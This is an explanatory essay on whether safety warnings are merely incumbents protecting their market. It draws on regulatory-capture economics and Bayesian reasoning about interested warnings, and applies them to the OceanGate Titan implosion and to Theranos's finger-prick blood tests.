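# When safety warnings are dismissed as incumbents protecting their market

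## What the accusation claims and how it can be tested

When critics warn that a new product is dangerous, the company selling it often answers that they are established competitors protecting their business. Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, gave this answer in a 2018 email about his Titan submersible, complaining that industry players used safety arguments to keep newcomers out. Blood-testing laboratories, taxi companies, crop-dusting pilots, dentists and drivers' unions have heard the same answer to their safety warnings, and large AI companies hear it when they ask governments to regulate AI.

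The established side in such a dispute is the incumbent: a firm, profession or workforce that loses if a newcomer succeeds. The newcomer is the entrant. The charge that a safety warning is only an incumbent protecting its market is, for short, the accusation. It packs three claims together:

1. The critics stand to gain if the entrant fails.
2. The danger they describe is not real, or is far smaller than they say.
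3. The rule they want would only block entry, and would make nobody safer.

People who make the accusation usually prove the claim about motive and let the audience infer the claims about the danger and the proposed rule. That inference fails because a warning can be both self-interested and true. A locksmith who says that a rival's cheap lock opens with a paperclip gains if customers believe it, but the lock may still open with a paperclip. Even if the danger is real, the proposed rule may not address it. If the locksmith asks for a law under which only people with ten years in the trade may sell locks, that law would not stop those people from selling locks that are just as bad.

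### Why economists suspect incumbents

The suspicion behind the accusation has a long history in economics. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can coerce people, which no private firm may lawfully do, and an industry can try to use that power. It can ask for cash, fixed prices, burdens on substitute products, or control over who may enter the market. Cash attracts new firms that claim a share of it, while control over entry keeps them out, so Stigler expected every industry or occupation with enough political power to seek that control. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

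Voters could in principle stop this, but few have reason to try. A rule that costs each household a few dollars a year is not worth an evening's study, while the firms that gain millions from it will pay for campaigns and lobbyists. Economists now call the result regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. (Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

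Stigler's study of truck regulation is the most useful part of the article here because its data show both a private motive and a public danger. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Serving a second station made a truck a competitor of the railroad without making it any harder on the road.

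Across the states, Stigler found stricter weight limits where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened the railroads most. He also found stricter limits where fewer roads had a good surface, which is where heavy trucks do most damage. For four-wheel trucks, an average rail haul 100 miles longer went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher, and ten percentage points more high-quality road went with a limit about 2,600 pounds higher. The road result calls for some caution because, as Stigler noted, states where trucks mattered more would also build better roads, and because the road estimate for six-wheel trucks is too imprecise to rely on. Still, someone who dismissed the weight limits as a railroad plot would have been right that they served the railroads, but may have been wrong to rule out road damage as a reason for them.

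Stigler left open how a rule that serves a few firms wins public support. Bruce Yandle offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. He had gone to Washington in 1976 to review costly regulations, and found to his surprise that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing the rules. He compared this to support for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when legal sellers are closed. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers supply money.

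In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added a point that helps test the claim about the rule: self-interest shows in a rule's details. Bootleggers, he observed, want a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. He listed some clues that a private interest has influenced a rule, including exemptions for existing producers, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and a requirement to use a particular technology when a limit on the harm itself would do. His main example was a provision of the 1977 Clean Air Act that required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States celebrated, and so did most environmental groups.

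An incumbent can also profit from a rule that it has to obey. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways to hurt a competitor. A firm that cuts its prices to ruin a rival loses money immediately and hopes to recover it later. A firm that raises its rival's costs can gain immediately, because the rival cuts output and the market price goes up. The incumbent profits if the price rises by more than its own costs, even if the rival stays in the market.

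In a hypothetical market, an incumbent makes a product for $80 and sells it for $100. A new mandatory standard adds $10 to an entrant's cost per unit but only $2 to the incumbent's, because the incumbent already does most of what the standard requires. If the market price then rises by $5, the incumbent earns $23 on each sale instead of $20. So the fact that a rule would also bind the incumbent is weak evidence that the incumbent wouldn't gain from it.

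These mechanisms give good reason to expect incumbents to support rules that burden entrants. But they would operate whether the danger is real or imaginary, so they don't help test the second claim. Salop and Scheffman allowed for cases in which buyers end up better off at the higher price because the product has become worth more to them, and a good safety standard could be such a case. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a similar point by the economist Sam Peltzman about drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it more easily than small ones, yet the requirement may on balance be good for health. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists his sweeping "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses.

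Capture can also lead to safety rules that are too weak. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* describes the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. Federal investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated. An industry can profit from a weak rule as easily as from a strict one, and those who oppose a rule also have a motive.

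### What an interested warning is worth

How much a warning from an interested party should change anyone's mind depends on how often such a party warns when the danger is real and how often it warns when there is none. The first frequency divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A reader can update a belief by converting the starting probability of danger to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability.

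Suppose one new product in five is dangerous, so the starting chance is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The table shows how a warning from each of four kinds of warner changes that chance. The frequencies are made up for illustration.

| Who warns | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
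| Incumbent with some regard for the facts | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Incumbent who warns regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Incumbent who attacks working products hardest | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14% |

Suppose 20 of 100 new products are dangerous. The disinterested expert warns about 16 of the dangerous products and 8 of the safe ones, so 16 of 24 warnings are true, or 67%. The incumbent with some regard for the facts warns about 18 of the dangerous products and 48 of the safe ones, so 18 of 66 warnings are true, or 27%. The incumbent who warns regardless of the facts does so for all 100, so 20% of the warnings are true, the same as the share of products that are dangerous. In *Good News and Bad News*, Paul Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal neutral because it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and so does not change anyone's starting belief.

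So proof of self-interest normally cancels the warning at most, which returns the chance of danger to 20%, not zero. An entrant who has shown that the critics would profit has not yet shown anything about the product.

Whether a 20% chance of danger is low or high depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* sets out this reasoning for competition law, where courts sometimes condemn harmless conduct and sometimes acquit harmful conduct, and a sensible legal rule weighs both errors. The same reasoning applies to safety. If letting a dangerous product through does nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. With those stakes, there is still a strong case for investigating even if the warning is given no weight.

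The ratio applies only to the bare fact that the incumbent warned. An incumbent may also provide a test result, an accident record or a calculation, which other people can check. The width of a crack in a photograph, for example, doesn't depend on who took the photograph. The incumbent may have picked its worst photographs, so readers need to discount the evidence somewhat for selection. Many people who make the accusation skip checking the evidence and treat the incumbent's motive as an answer to it.

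An incumbent's silence is also fairly good evidence that an entrant's product is safe, because the incumbent has every reason to complain. The incumbent in the second row of the table stays silent about 2 of the 20 dangerous products and 32 of the 80 safe ones. After its silence, the chance of danger falls to about 6%, almost as low as after silence from the disinterested expert (5%).

Only the last row of the table shows a version of the accusation that would count in the entrant's favour. If incumbents ignore bad products, which will fail without help, and focus on good ones, which take their customers, then a warning is a sign that the product works, and the chance of danger drops from 20% to 14%. This can happen, but only if dangerous products are also commercial failures, and people who rely on this argument seldom defend that condition. When a product is cheap, popular and dangerous,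 perhaps because the harm is rare or takes years to appear, the incumbent has as much to fear from it as from a good one, and the ratio goes back to 1 or above.

Warnings from more incumbents add little evidence, because the firms all face the same threat to their revenue. If one would warn about a safe product, the others probably would too. In the extreme case, where they always warn together, their combined ratio stays at 1.5 and the chance of danger at 27%, however many firms sign the letter. The same goes for a trade association and the academics it pays. If five firms each had a ratio of 1.5 and judged the product independently, their combined ratio would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the chance of danger would rise to 65%. Their warnings together would then be nearly as good as one disinterested expert's.

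A warning is much stronger evidence of danger when it comes from someone who doesn't share the incumbents' interest, and strongest when that person loses by speaking. An engineer employed by the entrant might speak up in only 30% of dangerous cases, for fear of dismissal, but in just 2% of safe ones. The engineer's warning is then 15 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one, which raises the chance of danger from 20% to 79%.

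Entrants have a commercial interest too, and nearly every company says its product is safe. If 95% of entrants with dangerous products say so, and 100% of those with safe ones, hearing the assurance should lower an outsider's estimate of the chance of danger only from 20% to 19%. The accusation against incumbents also comes from the entrant and is just as easy to make, so it deserves about the same weight. An outsider learns very little from either an incumbent's warning or an entrant's denial, and needs evidence that a safe entrant can produce more easily than a dangerous one.

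### What a refused test shows

Test results are evidence of this kind. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why with the example of a box that holds anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are and may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie, because the buyer can count them afterwards. If he says, "There are at least six," the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers who reason like this assume the worst that fits what they have heard, so the seller does best to tell them everything.

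Milgrom reached the same result in a model that covers regulated firms facing a regulator as well as salesmen facing customers. He also analysed a version in which the seller holds many facts but the listener can take in only a few. The seller then presents the most favourable ones, and a sensible listener assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. If a company publishes three good test runs out of fifty, a sensible reader would assume that the other 47 were no better than the worst of the three.

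In a safety dispute, an entrant with a safe product gains by proving it is safe, especially when incumbents are telling everyone it isn't. One way to prove it is third-party certification, in which a body that neither makes nor sells the product checks it against a standard. Sellers of electrical fittings in the United States have been able to buy such a check since 1894, when fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories. If a test is cheap and credible and the entrant refuses it, the refusal is evidence that the product is dangerous. Suppose 70% of entrants with dangerous products would refuse, compared with 10% of those with safe ones. A refusal is then 7 times as likely if the product is dangerous, and it raises the probability of danger from 20% to 64%, about as far as the expert's warning did.

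Everything here hangs on the 10%. The more good reasons a safe company has to refuse, the less its refusal means. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the research on why sellers so often stay silent in practice, and several of their reasons matter for safety disputes:

- *Cost.* When a test is expensive, only firms with very good products find it worth paying for, and the merely adequate stay silent along with the bad.
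- *Ignorance.* The argument assumes that the seller knows what is in the box. A firm that expects to have to publish its findings may avoid making any; a drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects.
- *Inattentive buyers.* If customers draw no conclusion from silence, a safe firm has little to gain by speaking. Restaurants rarely displayed their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to.
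- *Compromised testers.* Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous.

An entrant may also have trade secrets to protect, or may suspect that incumbents wrote the standard and sit on the body that applies it. If half of all safe entrants would refuse for reasons like these, the ratio falls from 7 to 1.4, and a refusal raises the chance of danger only to 26%. But these reasons can be checked. A tester bound to confidentiality who reports only a pass or a fail reveals very little about a design, and an entrant who distrusts one laboratory can propose another. An entrant who refuses every tester, at any price and on any terms, has no innocent explanation left for refusing.

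Silence is also more suspicious when the silent party should have more evidence. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, shows that a listener who expects the speaker to hold more evidence will respond less favourably to whatever the speaker discloses. A firm with one prototype may have no figures to show, but a firm with two years of paying customers has them, and people may fairly ask to see them. Likewise, an incumbent that has studied a rival's product for years and can offer only general alarm probably has no stronger evidence.

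### Three questions and three verdicts

Each dispute therefore raises three questions: who stood to gain, whether the danger was real, and whether the rule the critics wanted would have reduced it. Incumbents nearly always have something to gain, so the verdict on the accusation depends on the last two questions.

- **Upheld:** the danger was absent or far smaller than the critics claimed, and their rule mainly sought to block entry.
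- **Refuted:** the danger was real. This holds even if the critics would have made a fortune from the entrant's failure.
- **Mixed:** the answer differs from one danger to another or from one rule to another, as when an incumbent is right about one hazard and wrong about the next, or is right about the hazard and asks for a rule that would leave it in place.

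## The Titan submersible

OceanGate built Titan to take customers to the wreck of the Titanic, which lies about 3,840 metres down in the North Atlantic. A seat cost $250,000. On 18 June 2023 the submersible imploded on its way to the wreck and killed all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

Rush's 2018 email was a reply to the expedition leader Rob McCallum, who had urged him not to carry customers until an independent body had certified the vessel. According to the BBC's *Titan sub CEO dismissed safety warnings as 'baseless cries', emails show*, Rush complained that "industry players" were using safety as an argument against innovation and newcomers to "their small existing market". He took warnings that he would kill someone as a personal insult. McCallum says the exchange ended when OceanGate's lawyers threatened legal action.

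### Who stood to gain

McCallum was a competitor, or close to one. He ran his own expedition company and, according to Outside's *The False Hope That the Titan’s Passengers Might Have Been Saved*, had taken tourists to the Titanic in Soviet-era submersibles. Patrick Lahey, another critic, headed Triton Submarines, which builds submersibles. Rush expected a carbon-fibre vessel to be lighter than a metal one, carry more people and launch from ordinary ships. Such a vessel would have threatened both men's businesses.

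The best-known warning also came from the industry. In February 2018 members of the Marine Technology Society's submarine committee met at a conference and drafted a letter to Rush. They expressed "unanimous concern" about Titan and urged him to follow the rules of a classification society, a private body that checks ships and submersibles against safety standards. Dozens of people in the industry signed the letter.

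The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reported in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that the society never formally sent the letter, but Rush received it anyway. He told one signatory that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable". Titan had not yet dived deeper than 37 metres, so he still had time to change his plans.

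Rush was therefore right that many of his critics were in the business, but he probably overstated what they had to lose to him. As of 2023, only nine other submersibles could dive to 4,000 metres, and none was a passenger vessel, so Titan was taking few, if any, Titanic customers from other operators.

The critics also had something to lose if Titan failed. They warned in their letter of "serious consequences for everyone in the industry", and McCallum told Rush much the same. People who read about deaths in one submersible may avoid all of them. The incumbents could have lost more business after a fatal accident than through competition from a safe Titan, so they had a reason to care whether the danger was real.

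McCallum had also turned down money from OceanGate. He quit consulting for the company because of his concerns. Taylor (2023), in *I don't want to be a tattletale*, recounts that Rush asked McCallum to come back after the email exchange and threatened to sue when he said no.

### Critics who lost by speaking

David Lochridge was OceanGate's director of marine operations, a submersible pilot who had sold his home in Glasgow and moved his family to Washington State for the job. In January 2018 he gave Rush an inspection report on the first hull. It described "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (separated layers and small holes) in the ends that workers had cut off the carbon-fibre cylinder.

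OceanGate fired him within days. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, and told its investigator that the cut-off pieces were "like Swiss cheese". OceanGate sued him for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, among other things, and he dropped the complaint. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation, which reported on the accident in August 2025, said the government missed an opportunity to step in when it didn't investigate his complaint promptly.

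Lochridge gained nothing from Titan's failure and lost his job over his report. He had also pointed to physical evidence that anyone could inspect. When the NTSB examined a piece cut from the end of Titan's first hull, it found multiple delaminations and voids, as he had said.

Tony Nissen, the director of engineering, was the next senior employee to object. He had designed the first hull and, according to Vanity Fair (2023), had argued with Lochridge. In spring 2019 he refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition, and OceanGate fired him in July. He later told the Marine Board that the hull had been flexing too much and that its alarms had indicated serious structural problems.

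His evidence is weaker than Lochridge's in some ways. He testified after five people had died, when he had good reason to present himself as cautious. He also said that, according to Rush, board members blamed him for the failed hull, so OceanGate may have fired him for the design as much as for the refusal. Still, when he refused to approve his own design, he had little to gain by inventing a problem with it.

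The University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory was one of two outside organisations that had worked on the design. It began working with OceanGate around 2013, after proposing a project worth about $5 million, and they separated in May 2017 over engineering disagreements. The laboratory objected to housing the motor controllers in glass spheres, because such spheres had sometimes failed unexpectedly at great depth. That dispute wasn't about the hull, but the laboratory's engineer testified that the hull design was unfinished when they separated and that nobody had fully understood why scale models of it had failed.

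Boeing, which had studied the hull's feasibility, was more positive, but its engineers thought the design would be viable only after significant further work on manufacturing, materials and assembly. Boeing and the laboratory had no tourist submersible to protect, and both might have earned more if the project had continued. Both identified what OceanGate still had to find out before anyone could trust the hull, though neither predicted a disaster in these documents.

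### How the hull weakened

Builders of deep-diving submersibles usually put people inside a steel or titanium sphere, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Titan's passengers sat in a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The cylinder wall was many thin layers of fibre set in resin. This material is very strong along its fibres, but Boeing warned that its strength between layers was about a hundred times lower.

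The layers can start separating at any bubble or wrinkle in the wall. Each dive squeezes the hull and then releases it, which can make the damage worse, so a hull may be weaker after ten dives than it was on the first.

Separated layers also buckle more easily. A wall's resistance to bending grows roughly with the cube of its thickness. Titan's wall was about five inches thick, which gives 5³, or 125. If the innermost inch comes loose and slides against the other four, the figure drops to 1³ + 4³, or 65, so that part of the wall loses about half its stiffness.

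One successful dive was little proof that the first hull was safe. In December 2018 Rush took it down alone to 3,939 metres, and OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. Rush clearly believed this, since he had risked his life on it. In April 2019 he went down again with three other people, including Karl Stanley, who ran his own submersible business. Stanley heard sharp noises like gunshots from one area of the hull. Three days later he wrote to Rush that the noises suggested a local defect that was getting worse.

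On 29 May one of Titan's pilots looked behind the hull's inner lining and saw a crack about four feet long, extending a third of the way around the hull. The NTSB reports that the crack had started from a delamination inside the wall. Stanley was an incumbent, but he had made a specific claim to Rush that OceanGate could check, and the claim was correct.

According to a former OceanGate director, Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within three weeks. Pressure tests in October led the company to reduce the hull's depth limit to 3,000 metres, too shallow for the Titanic. It had already told customers that the 2019 expedition would not go ahead because the support ship had withdrawn, without mentioning the crack. Rush did say publicly in January 2020 that tests had found signs of fatigue.

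OceanGate then built a second hull, which later imploded. Calculations put its implosion depth at about 7,500 metres. But in 2020 a one-third-scale model imploded at 2,800 metres, and OceanGate stopped a test of another at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail. The company blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and changed its method, curing five one-inch layers in turn and gluing them together. It never tested a hull or model made this way to destruction.

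In 2021 the new full-size hull survived a pressure test to 4,200 metres, about 9% deeper than the Titanic. OceanGate then knew that the hull could reach the wreck, but not how many dives it could survive.

Rush relied on sensors to warn him when the hull was wearing out. Some detected the sound of cracking, and others, called strain gauges, measured how much the hull deformed. According to Fortune (2023), Lochridge had objected in 2018 that the acoustic system would only detect parts that were about to fail, often "milliseconds before an implosion". OceanGate also set the alarm levels using data from earlier hulls and models, which it had built using different methods.

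On 15 July 2022, as Titan came up from its 80th dive, people inside it and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The sensors picked up a burst of noise, and the readings from some strain gauges jumped. Until then, strain had risen linearly with depth. From dive 81 onwards, some gauges' readings were no longer linear near the surface, though they still were at greater depths.

The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated. The separated layers could respond to pressure differently than they had in the intact hull when the submersible was near the surface, but they behaved much as before at greater depths.

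OceanGate had the same measurements, but it plotted strain against time instead of depth, which made dives hard to compare. Rush looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Titan made three more dives that month, two of them to the Titanic. It then sat uncovered in a parking lot in Newfoundland for part of the winter, and in 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 nautical miles over open ocean. It imploded on its first deep dive of the year.

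### What the three investigations found

The Marine Board called the deaths preventable and said the main cause was OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice in safety, testing and maintenance. The company had never worked out how many dives the hull could survive, had kept using it after incidents without inspecting it properly, and had used firings to discourage staff from raising concerns. The Maritime Executive reports that the Coast Guard's experts said the hull probably failed at either the glued joint by the forward dome or the carbon fibre near that end.

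The NTSB reported in October 2025 that the hull failed by local buckling, meaning that one part of its wall gave way. It traced this to the separated layers and to further damage after dive 82. Freezing water or the long tow may have caused that later damage, but the NTSB could not establish which, if either, did.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded in its *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, that Titan's cylinder had likely weakened with each dive until it imploded. OceanGate had never checked whether the finished cylinder was as strong as the design assumed.

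The three bodies differ somewhat on where and how the damage developed, but all found that OceanGate had not properly tested its hull. The 2018 warnings concerned the first hull and the deaths occurred in the second, but both hulls were dangerous. The first cracked within about 16 months of its first dive, and OceanGate then put people in a replacement without establishing its strength either.

### Whether a classification society could have approved it

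Rush's best argument was that his critics were asking for a certification he couldn't get. The Los Angeles Times' *Experts’ repeated warnings about Titan’s construction will be key part of investigation* (2023) quotes him asking, "how can you do something new and get certified?" If no classification society could approve a new kind of hull, requiring its approval would protect existing designs.

To class a submersible, a classification society reviews the plans before and during construction, watches the critical tests, inspects the finished vessel and returns for regular surveys. A reviewer could have found some of Titan's problems from the documents. For example, the window's manufacturer would certify it only to 1,000 metres, about a quarter of the depth of the wreck.

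Triton's Limiting Factor shows that a classification society could approve an ambitious new submersible. It carries two people to 11,000 metres, nearly three times the depth of the Titanic. Triton sent the hull to a pressure chamber in Russia for testing, and the society DNV classed the vessel. All nine submersibles that could dive beyond 4,000 metres had either gone through classification or met a military standard.

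But Limiting Factor has a titanium hull, and engineers already knew how titanium behaves in the deep sea. Carbon-fibre hulls had no recognised standard, so certification would have been harder for Rush than for Triton. The NTSB points out that classification societies do have a procedure for owners to prove a new technology safe. Rush would have had to supply the evidence himself, probably by building several models with the final construction method and testing them until they broke. OceanGate needed those results whether or not it wanted a certificate.

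The company had planned to have Titan classed. It gave up in 2018, when Rush decided that the process would take too long, and its first director of engineering recalled that he was under heavy pressure for money. McCallum estimated that classification made up about a quarter of the cost of Limiting Factor, which was reportedly $35 million, so almost $9 million. A 2023 customs declaration valued Titan and its launch platform together at $4.2 million. A classification requirement would therefore have been a much heavier burden for a company trying to build cheaply.

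Those figures probably overstate what Titan would have needed, since Limiting Factor had to withstand far greater pressure. Some important tests were also affordable. When OceanGate tested its cracked first hull, five days in a pressure chamber cost $60,200, about a quarter of the price of one seat. By the earlier reasoning about refused tests, cost is a weak excuse for skipping tests at this price, though a fair one for a company that cannot pay.

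In a 2019 blog post, OceanGate also argued that classification could not ensure safety because surveys happened at most once a year and did not make crews follow procedures. That is true, but it is a reason to do more than classification requires. An annual survey of Titan would probably have fallen between the bang in July 2022 and the last dive 11 months later.

Rush accepted that the existing rules kept people safe. In 2019 he called the industry "obscenely safe" because of its regulations, but complained that they had stopped it from innovating or growing. Victor Vescovo, the explorer who commissioned Limiting Factor, said that no one had died or suffered a serious injury in a deep-diving submersible in the 50 years before Titan. Rush could reasonably ask whether so much safety justified the lost innovation and growth, but that is a different complaint from saying that the rules only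 protect incumbents.

The NTSB and the Canadian board have since recommended making international guidelines for passenger submersibles mandatory. Under those guidelines, a vessel should meet the requirements of a recognised body, usually a classification society, or standards that its country of registration accepts. Neither board sells submersibles, and both recommended something close to what the industry had asked of Rush in 2018. This refutes his accusation that the industry was protecting its market, although some of the people he accused were his competitors.

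## Theranos and finger-prick blood testing

Theranos was a Californian company that promised to run laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Other laboratories usually use tubes of blood from a vein in the arm. Elizabeth Holmes, its founder and chief executive, said Theranos had its own compact machine, code-named Edison, that needed far less blood. By June 2014 investors had put at least $400 million into the company, at a valuation of about $9 billion.

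Holmes also pledged never to charge more than half of what Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays for a test. Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, the two leading independent US laboratories, would have had to match those prices or lose customers, so they had a lot to gain if Theranos failed.

On 15 October 2015 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation by John Carreyrou, who had talked to former employees and seen internal emails. Parloff (2015), in *Are the Wall Street Journal’s allegations about Theranos true?*, summarised its main claims. At the end of 2014 Theranos ran only about 15 to 20 of its more than 200 tests on its own device. For about 60 others, it diluted finger-prick blood to make enough liquid for a conventional machine. Dilution can make a result less reliable because the laboratory has to multiply the reading to correct for it, which also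 multiplies any error. The remaining tests, more than 130, used blood from a vein and conventional machines.

Theranos replied that the Wall Street Journal article rested on "baseless assertions by inexperienced and disgruntled former employees and industry incumbents". It also blamed "entrenched interests that will do anything to prevent change" in the statement, which Business Insider published in full in *Theranos calls explosive WSJ story questioning its technology 'baseless' and 'erroneous'*. Holmes said on television the same day that this was what happened to people who worked to change things. A week later, she told the Journal's technology conference that the newspaper had got the story wrong and that "regulators have looked at it", according to *Blood-test startup Theranos defends 'integrity'* (2015).

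Theranos then published a 6,000-word rebuttal. RealClearHealth's *Here's the Data We Need to See from Theranos* (2015) points out that it contained no data.

### Who raised the doubts

The accusation fits Quest and LabCorp well enough, but most of the people who publicly doubted Theranos had no laboratory business to protect. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, raised doubts months before the Wall Street Journal did. In January 2015 he searched PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, for work by Theranos. In *Stealth research*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Ioannidis (2015) reported finding only two articles coauthored by Theranos employees, neither of them about the company's technology.

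Ioannidis argued only that outsiders had no way to tell whether the tests were wrong. He told The Stanford Daily that Theranos's lawyers had tried to get him to recant or soften his criticism. He refused, according to BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos’ Research*. Eleftherios Diamandis, who headed clinical biochemistry at a Toronto hospital, also asked in 2015 why Theranos had published nothing in peer-reviewed journals.

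Erika Cheung joined Theranos in October 2013, soon after graduating from Berkeley. *Startup Ethics*, an article about the conduct of the company's scientists and engineers, reports that she had to run a vitamin D test on an Edison machine. She first ran a quality-control check, using a sample whose true value the laboratory already knew. The Edison failed twice, each time giving an answer more than two standard deviations from that value.

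A colleague from the research department then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's blood and sent out the result. Cheung testified at Holmes's trial that this happened often and, as *Startup Ethics* recounts, that Theranos had no definition of an outlier. Without one, staff can turn almost any failed check into a pass by deleting the readings that made it fail.

Tyler Shultz, another young employee, had the same worries about the Edison's quality checks. His grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the Theranos board. Tyler Shultz complained to Holmes, resigned in 2014 and became one of Carreyrou's sources. Theranos's lawyers pursued him, and he has said that his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Cheung also received a legal threat, and in 2015 she wrote to the federal laboratory regulator.

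Neither of the two Theranos critics had a stake in Quest or LabCorp, though they were former employees, as the company said, and may well have been disgruntled. Both suffered for speaking up, as David Lochridge did at OceanGate.

### The Mount Sinai study

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York ran the first independent test of Theranos's results. In July 2015 they bought tests for 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, published by Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues in March 2016, compared 22 common tests at Theranos, LabCorp and Quest.

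Each person gave blood four times within six and a half hours. The first and last draws were from a vein, and the researchers split each into six tubes for LabCorp and Quest. In between, the person visited two Theranos outlets for finger-stick samples. With 14 samples per person and 22 tests, the study produced more than 18,000 measurements.

IndustryWeek's *Theranos Tests Less Reliable Than Standard Ones, Study Finds* (2016) gives the main results:

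| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results outside the normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Out-of-range results per person, over 22 tests | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The second row simply multiplies the percentages by 22. A healthy customer of Theranos could expect about one more abnormal result than a customer of the other two. Each one may lead to a repeat test, a visit to a doctor or needless worry. (The study's headline figure of "1.6 times more often" is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the percentages is closer to 1.5.)

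Theranos also failed to get a result from 2.2% of samples, which almost never happened at the other laboratories. Its total cholesterol readings were 9.3% lower on average, according to Shacat's *Theranos Questions Findings That Cast a Shadow on its Tests*. Someone with a reading of 210 elsewhere would get about 190 from Theranos, below the usual cut-off of 200. The researchers warned that such errors could lead doctors to wrongly start or withhold statins.

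This evidence is weaker than it may look. Most Theranos results agreed with those from LabCorp and Quest, which also disagreed with each other to a degree that surprised the researchers. Of the 22 tests, 15 varied significantly between services. No reference laboratory established the true values, so the study can't prove which company was right about anyone's cholesterol. Kidd and colleagues acknowledge that they judged each result by the testing company's own normal range, so a company with narrower ranges would report more abnormal results even if its measurements were perfect. Because Theranos kept its methods secret, the researchers were testing its service as a whole, not the Edison in particular.

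Theranos called the study "flawed and inaccurate". Its most serious objection was that drawing blood from a vein first can spoil a finger-stick sample taken afterwards. *Theranos Is Dealt Another Blow, With ‘Abnormal’ Results In New Lab Study* (Parloff, 2016) reports the researchers' reply that they had taken the finger-stick sample first half the time. Their published diagram suggests they did this only for the second pair of samples. Everyone had already given blood from a vein by then, so the objection still has some force.

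The company also made a similar accusation against the scientists, complaining that two of them had ties to NuMedii, a "potential competitor". One of them, Joel Dudley, did own shares in NuMedii, but the scientists replied that the firm worked on drug discovery and had never planned to test blood. Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health and a family charity funded the study.

Theranos promised to publish its own data in the coming months. In July 2016, Kidd and colleagues put all their data and analysis code online, where Theranos or anyone else could check them.

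### What the federal inspectors found

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates medical laboratories in the United States, inspected the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California, in autumn 2015, partly in response to a complaint. Its inspectors had access to the records that outsiders had been asking for.

According to Fortune (2016), they found that 29% of quality-control checks on the company's own devices in October 2014 fell outside the range Theranos considered acceptable. If the limit is two standard deviations, a properly working machine should fail about 5% of checks by chance. One hormone test failed 87% of its checks in February 2015 (Managed Care's *Federal Report*), but Theranos kept using the machines.

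A letter from CMS (2016) reports how widely results varied when the laboratory tested the same sample repeatedly. The protocol that inspectors saw generally allowed a standard deviation of up to 15% of the average. Theranos later submitted a different protocol that allowed 20%, along with figures from 18.7% to 63.8%. At 63.8%, if a sample's average reading is 100, about a third of the readings will fall below 36 or above 164, so a doctor could do very little with a single result.

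CMS found five major failures and concluded that one of them, in blood-cell and clotting tests, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) quotes the legal definition, which covers practices that have caused serious harm or are likely to cause it, so the finding did not prove that a patient had been injured.

According to KQED, Theranos responded that the jeopardy finding did not apply to the whole laboratory. This was correct, and much of the finding concerned conventional machines. The finding is therefore better evidence that Theranos ran a bad laboratory than that the Edison didn't work, for which the evidence is the failed quality checks.

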